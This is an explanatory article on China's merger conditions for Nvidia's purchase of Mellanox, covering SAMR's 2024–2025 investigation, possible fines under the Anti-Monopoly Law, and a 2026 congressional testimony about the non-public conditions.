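Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox needed China's approval because Mellanox did so much business there. In 2019, Mellanox earned $372 million of its roughly $1.3 billion revenue in China, according to Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026). SAMR worried that the combined company could restrict competition in GPU accelerators and two kinds of networking equipment. Customers who needed Nvidia's chips might have to buy Mellanox's networking equipment too, or find that rival equipment no longer worked well with the chips.

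SAMR approved the purchase in April 2020 on seven conditions and published five of them, which EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026) describes:

- **Bundling:** Nvidia and Mellanox may not force customers to buy their products together or impose unreasonable terms.
- **Supply:** They must keep supplying the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.
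- **Interoperability:** Nvidia's accelerators must work with other companies' networking equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies' accelerators.
- **Open-source software:** Mellanox must keep its open-source commitments for the software that machines in a cluster use to exchange data, whether in pairs or as a group.
- **Protection of information:** Nvidia must protect what it learns from other manufacturers, which have to share technical details with it to make their products compatible.

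SAMR withheld the other two as confidential. The law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* notes that neither SAMR nor its predecessor had published a redacted merger decision before. Because Mellanox sold to Chinese supercomputing customers, the firm tentatively assumed that SAMR made the redactions for national security reasons.

The conditions have no expiry date. After six years, in April 2026, Nvidia became free to apply to have them lifted, but they bind the company until SAMR agrees.

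### The investigation of December 2024

Chinese state media reported on 9 December 2024 that SAMR had opened an investigation into Nvidia over the Mellanox purchase. Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% that day, a loss of $89 billion in market value according to Fortune (2024), or more than five times the company's China revenue for fiscal 2025. Nvidia responded that it "competes on merit", according to Caixin Global's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025). This is a defence against a charge of abusing market power, but it doesn't address whether Nvidia broke merger conditions.

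A week before the announcement, BIS had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and added 140 organizations, most of them Chinese, to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Nvidia investigation looks like part of the same response. Nvidia had been selling weaker chips in China since 2022, so if that was the alleged offense, SAMR had waited more than two years to act. We can't judge from the timing whether the legal complaint had merit.

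### What Nvidia told investors

In its 10-K, filed about eleven weeks later, Nvidia wrote that "regulators in China" were investigating whether its compliance with US export controls "discriminates unfairly" against customers in the Chinese market. It warned that it could face penalties or restrictions on its business if the regulators ruled against it, but did not estimate the cost.

The sentence about the investigation states a fact, while the one after it is a warning, but the description of the case is Nvidia's own. SAMR had publicly cited Chinese antitrust law and the conditions it placed on the Mellanox purchase, not US export controls. Nvidia did not name SAMR and emphasized the export controls, which it had to obey. However, it had chosen to accept the supply condition in return for permission to buy Mellanox.

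The phrase "discriminates unfairly" closely matches the wording of the supply condition, which suggests that this was the promise at issue. The other four public conditions have little to do with export controls. For example, a chip weaker than the one Nvidia sells elsewhere can still work with a competitor's network.

### Could Nvidia obey both governments?

The conflict developed in stages:

1. In April 2020, Nvidia promised to keep supplying accelerators to China on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. US law then allowed it to sell its strongest chips to most Chinese customers.
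2. From August 2022, US controls in effect barred Nvidia from selling its strongest chips in China, and from October 2023 the A800 and H800 as well.
3. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H20 instead, while customers in most rich countries could buy the H100.
4. From April to August 2025, Nvidia could not sell even the H20 there.

Whether this broke the supply condition depends on how one reads it.

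It is unclear which products the condition covers. A duty to "continue" supplying accelerators might apply only to the kinds of product Nvidia sold in 2020, or also to every later generation, including the H100, which did not exist when Nvidia made the promise. SAMR is very unlikely to have intended the narrower reading, because the obligation lasts at least six years and a condition limited to 2020 products would have become useless within a few.

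The meaning of "nondiscriminatory" matters more. Nvidia has a good defense if the condition compares Chinese customers with one another, because the US rules kept the H100 from all of them, but if it compares them with customers abroad, Nvidia plainly treated them worse. The 10-K's wording implies that SAMR was considering the comparison with customers abroad. SAMR's original concern, that the merged company might use its power to squeeze customers and competitors, fits a comparison among Chinese customers better.

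Nvidia can argue that a US export ban excuses its failure to supply. SAMR's general rules on abuse of market dominance accept force majeure and other objective obstacles as reasons for refusing to sell, and Nvidia's executives could face prosecution for ignoring a ban. Nvidia can also point out that it tried to keep supplying China by designing the H20 to be about as powerful as US rules permitted. And both sides knew in 2020 that US law could interfere with sales, because BIS had blacklisted the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon the year before.

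SAMR has not published its reasoning, but it could reply that a foreign government's order does not excuse a company from its obligations under Chinese law. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organizations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and companies. If US controls counted as an excuse, the US government could in effect cancel a condition set by China, while Nvidia kept the company it was allowed to buy on that condition.

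A clause making the supply duty subject to export law would settle much of this, but none of the five public conditions, as EconoTimes describes them, contains one. China Money Network's *Nvidia's China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026), a rewrite of a CBS News investigation, says that Nvidia's filings describe duties both to keep supplying accelerators and to follow "applicable U.S. export controls". The filings show how Nvidia understood its position, but SAMR did not have to share that view.

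Without such a clause, Nvidia's case is stronger on fairness than under Chinese law. Nobody could reasonably expect it to commit a crime in the United States to keep a promise in China, but a Chinese regulator can still hold Nvidia responsible for resolving the conflict. Nvidia cannot do that alone, because only the US government can grant licenses and only SAMR can lift the conditions.

China's own conduct weakens the complaint that Nvidia supplied too little, because China has also discouraged customers from buying what Nvidia offers. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Beijing later restricted imports of the H200.

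### The preliminary finding of September 2025

SAMR announced on 15 September 2025 that Nvidia had violated the Anti-Monopoly Law and the conditions on its Mellanox acquisition, and that the regulator would investigate further. The statement, which MLex's *Nvidia faces further China probe over antitrust, Mellanox acquisition issues* (2025) calls brief, was a single sentence that did not identify the condition, the products or the conduct.

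Nvidia replied that it complied with the law in all respects and would cooperate with government agencies as they evaluated the effect of export controls on competition. It later told investors that the findings related to its compliance with those controls, which required it to supply less powerful products to China. That explanation is the most specific public account of the case, but it comes from the accused company.

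The timing was again convenient for Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reported that US and Chinese officials were about to begin a second day of trade talks in Madrid. China had also opened an antidumping investigation over the weekend. An unfinished case was useful in such talks because China could offer to drop it or threaten to complete it.

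### How large could the fine be?

China amended its Anti-Monopoly Law on 1 August 2022, raising the maximum fines for breaking merger rules. The previous maximum was 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The maximum is now 10% of the previous year's sales if the violation restricts or might restrict competition, and 5 million yuan, about $700,000, if it does not. In especially serious cases, SAMR can multiply a fine by two to five. It can also order a company to undo a merger, though separating Mellanox from Nvidia after so many years would be very difficult.

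The case therefore depends largely on whether Nvidia's conduct harmed competition. Chinese AI companies that could not buy H100s were at a disadvantage against foreign ones, but Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gained customers because Nvidia could not sell its best products. A regulator concerned with competition in the accelerator market would have trouble showing that Nvidia had shut out its rivals by selling a worse chip.

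The law does not specify whether "sales" means sales in China or worldwide, or which year counts as the previous one. In 2021, SAMR fined Alibaba 4% of its 2019 sales in China, using the year before it opened the case. In 2015, another Chinese agency fined Qualcomm based on its China sales in 2013, the year that investigation began. Both cases concerned abuse of dominance, not merger conditions, but they suggest that SAMR would use China sales. The Alibaba case points to Nvidia's fiscal 2024 as the relevant year, and the Qualcomm case to fiscal 2025.

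| Fiscal year | 10% of China revenue, billing basis | 10% of China revenue, headquarters basis | 10% of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 2025 | $1.7 billion | $2.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| 2026 | – | $2.0 billion | about $21.6 billion |

The billing basis is probably closer to what SAMR would count as sales in China, since the headquarters basis includes purchases that Chinese companies make abroad, though neither was designed for calculating fines. These amounts are maximums, and Alibaba's fine was well below the limit. Even $2.5 billion would be less than the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took when the US government restricted the H20. A fine calculated on China sales would hurt Nvidia less than an order restricting its business there.

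### After the truce

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. A White House fact sheet published two days later said that China would take steps to end its investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust cases. This description covers the Nvidia investigation, but the fact sheet did not name Nvidia.

More than a year later, SAMR had still not announced its final findings, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), a Reuters story of 3 December. It had not publicly closed the case either. SAMR may have suspended the work under the truce or may be keeping the case for a later dispute. Either way, Nvidia's legal position is the same, because the preliminary finding stands and the seven conditions remain in force.

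### What Nvidia's general counsel told Congress

The two confidential conditions attracted little attention until 2 December 2026, when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave an interview under oath to two committees of the House of Representatives. The transcript came out five days later with *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

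Teter confirmed that Nvidia had made China a concession that is not in the published documents. According to *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), Nvidia agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel. Teter said Nvidia had already planned to do so. He objected to the word "confidential" and preferred "non-public" because, he said, Nvidia was not hiding the terms from Congress.

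In his view, China's regulators did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get (Broadband Breakfast, *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology*, 2026). This concern makes legal sense because US export rules cover everything located in the United States, but cover foreign technology only in certain circumstances, such as when it contains enough controlled American content. Keeping the engineers in Israel gave Chinese buyers some protection, but that protection has weakened because BIS has since extended its control over foreign-made chips.

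In *Moolenaar: NVIDIA's Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, chairman John Moolenaar called the concession a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" not to bring critical technology to the United States. Nvidia made the agreement with a government regulator as part of a merger review whose existence and main terms were public. Moolenaar was right that an American company had promised a foreign government to keep some of its technology work out of the United States. If Nvidia had no plans to move that work, the promise changed little in 2020, but it limited what the company could do later.

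Globes reports that this promise was one of SAMR's two confidential conditions, but Reuters could not establish this before the transcript came out. Teter's account of a concession redacted in documents makes it likely that the promise was one of the conditions, though the other would still be unexplained.

CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) reports that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get around US export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia chips. Its evidence comes from Chinese corporate filings. One company, majority-owned by a state fund, disclosed in May 2024 that it had built a cluster of about 1,000 H800s with Nvidia's Mellanox networking. Another filing shows that hundreds of H800s were installed in Shanghai in November 2023 under a contract signed that September.

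These filings show that Chinese state-linked companies used the chips, but not that anyone broke the law. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until 23 October 2023, and the filings do not show when these chips entered the country. They also do not show that the agreement caused the sales. SAMR had published the supply condition in 2020, and Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to sell every chip the law allowed.

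Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by China Money Network, argues more narrowly that a deal that gives Beijing leverage over Nvidia is itself a security problem for the United States. The SAMR investigation supports this, because Nvidia accepted the conditions before the US chip controls existed, and China later used the conditions to pressure the company for obeying those controls. If the promise about Israel is one of the seven conditions, it too will bind Nvidia until SAMR lifts it.
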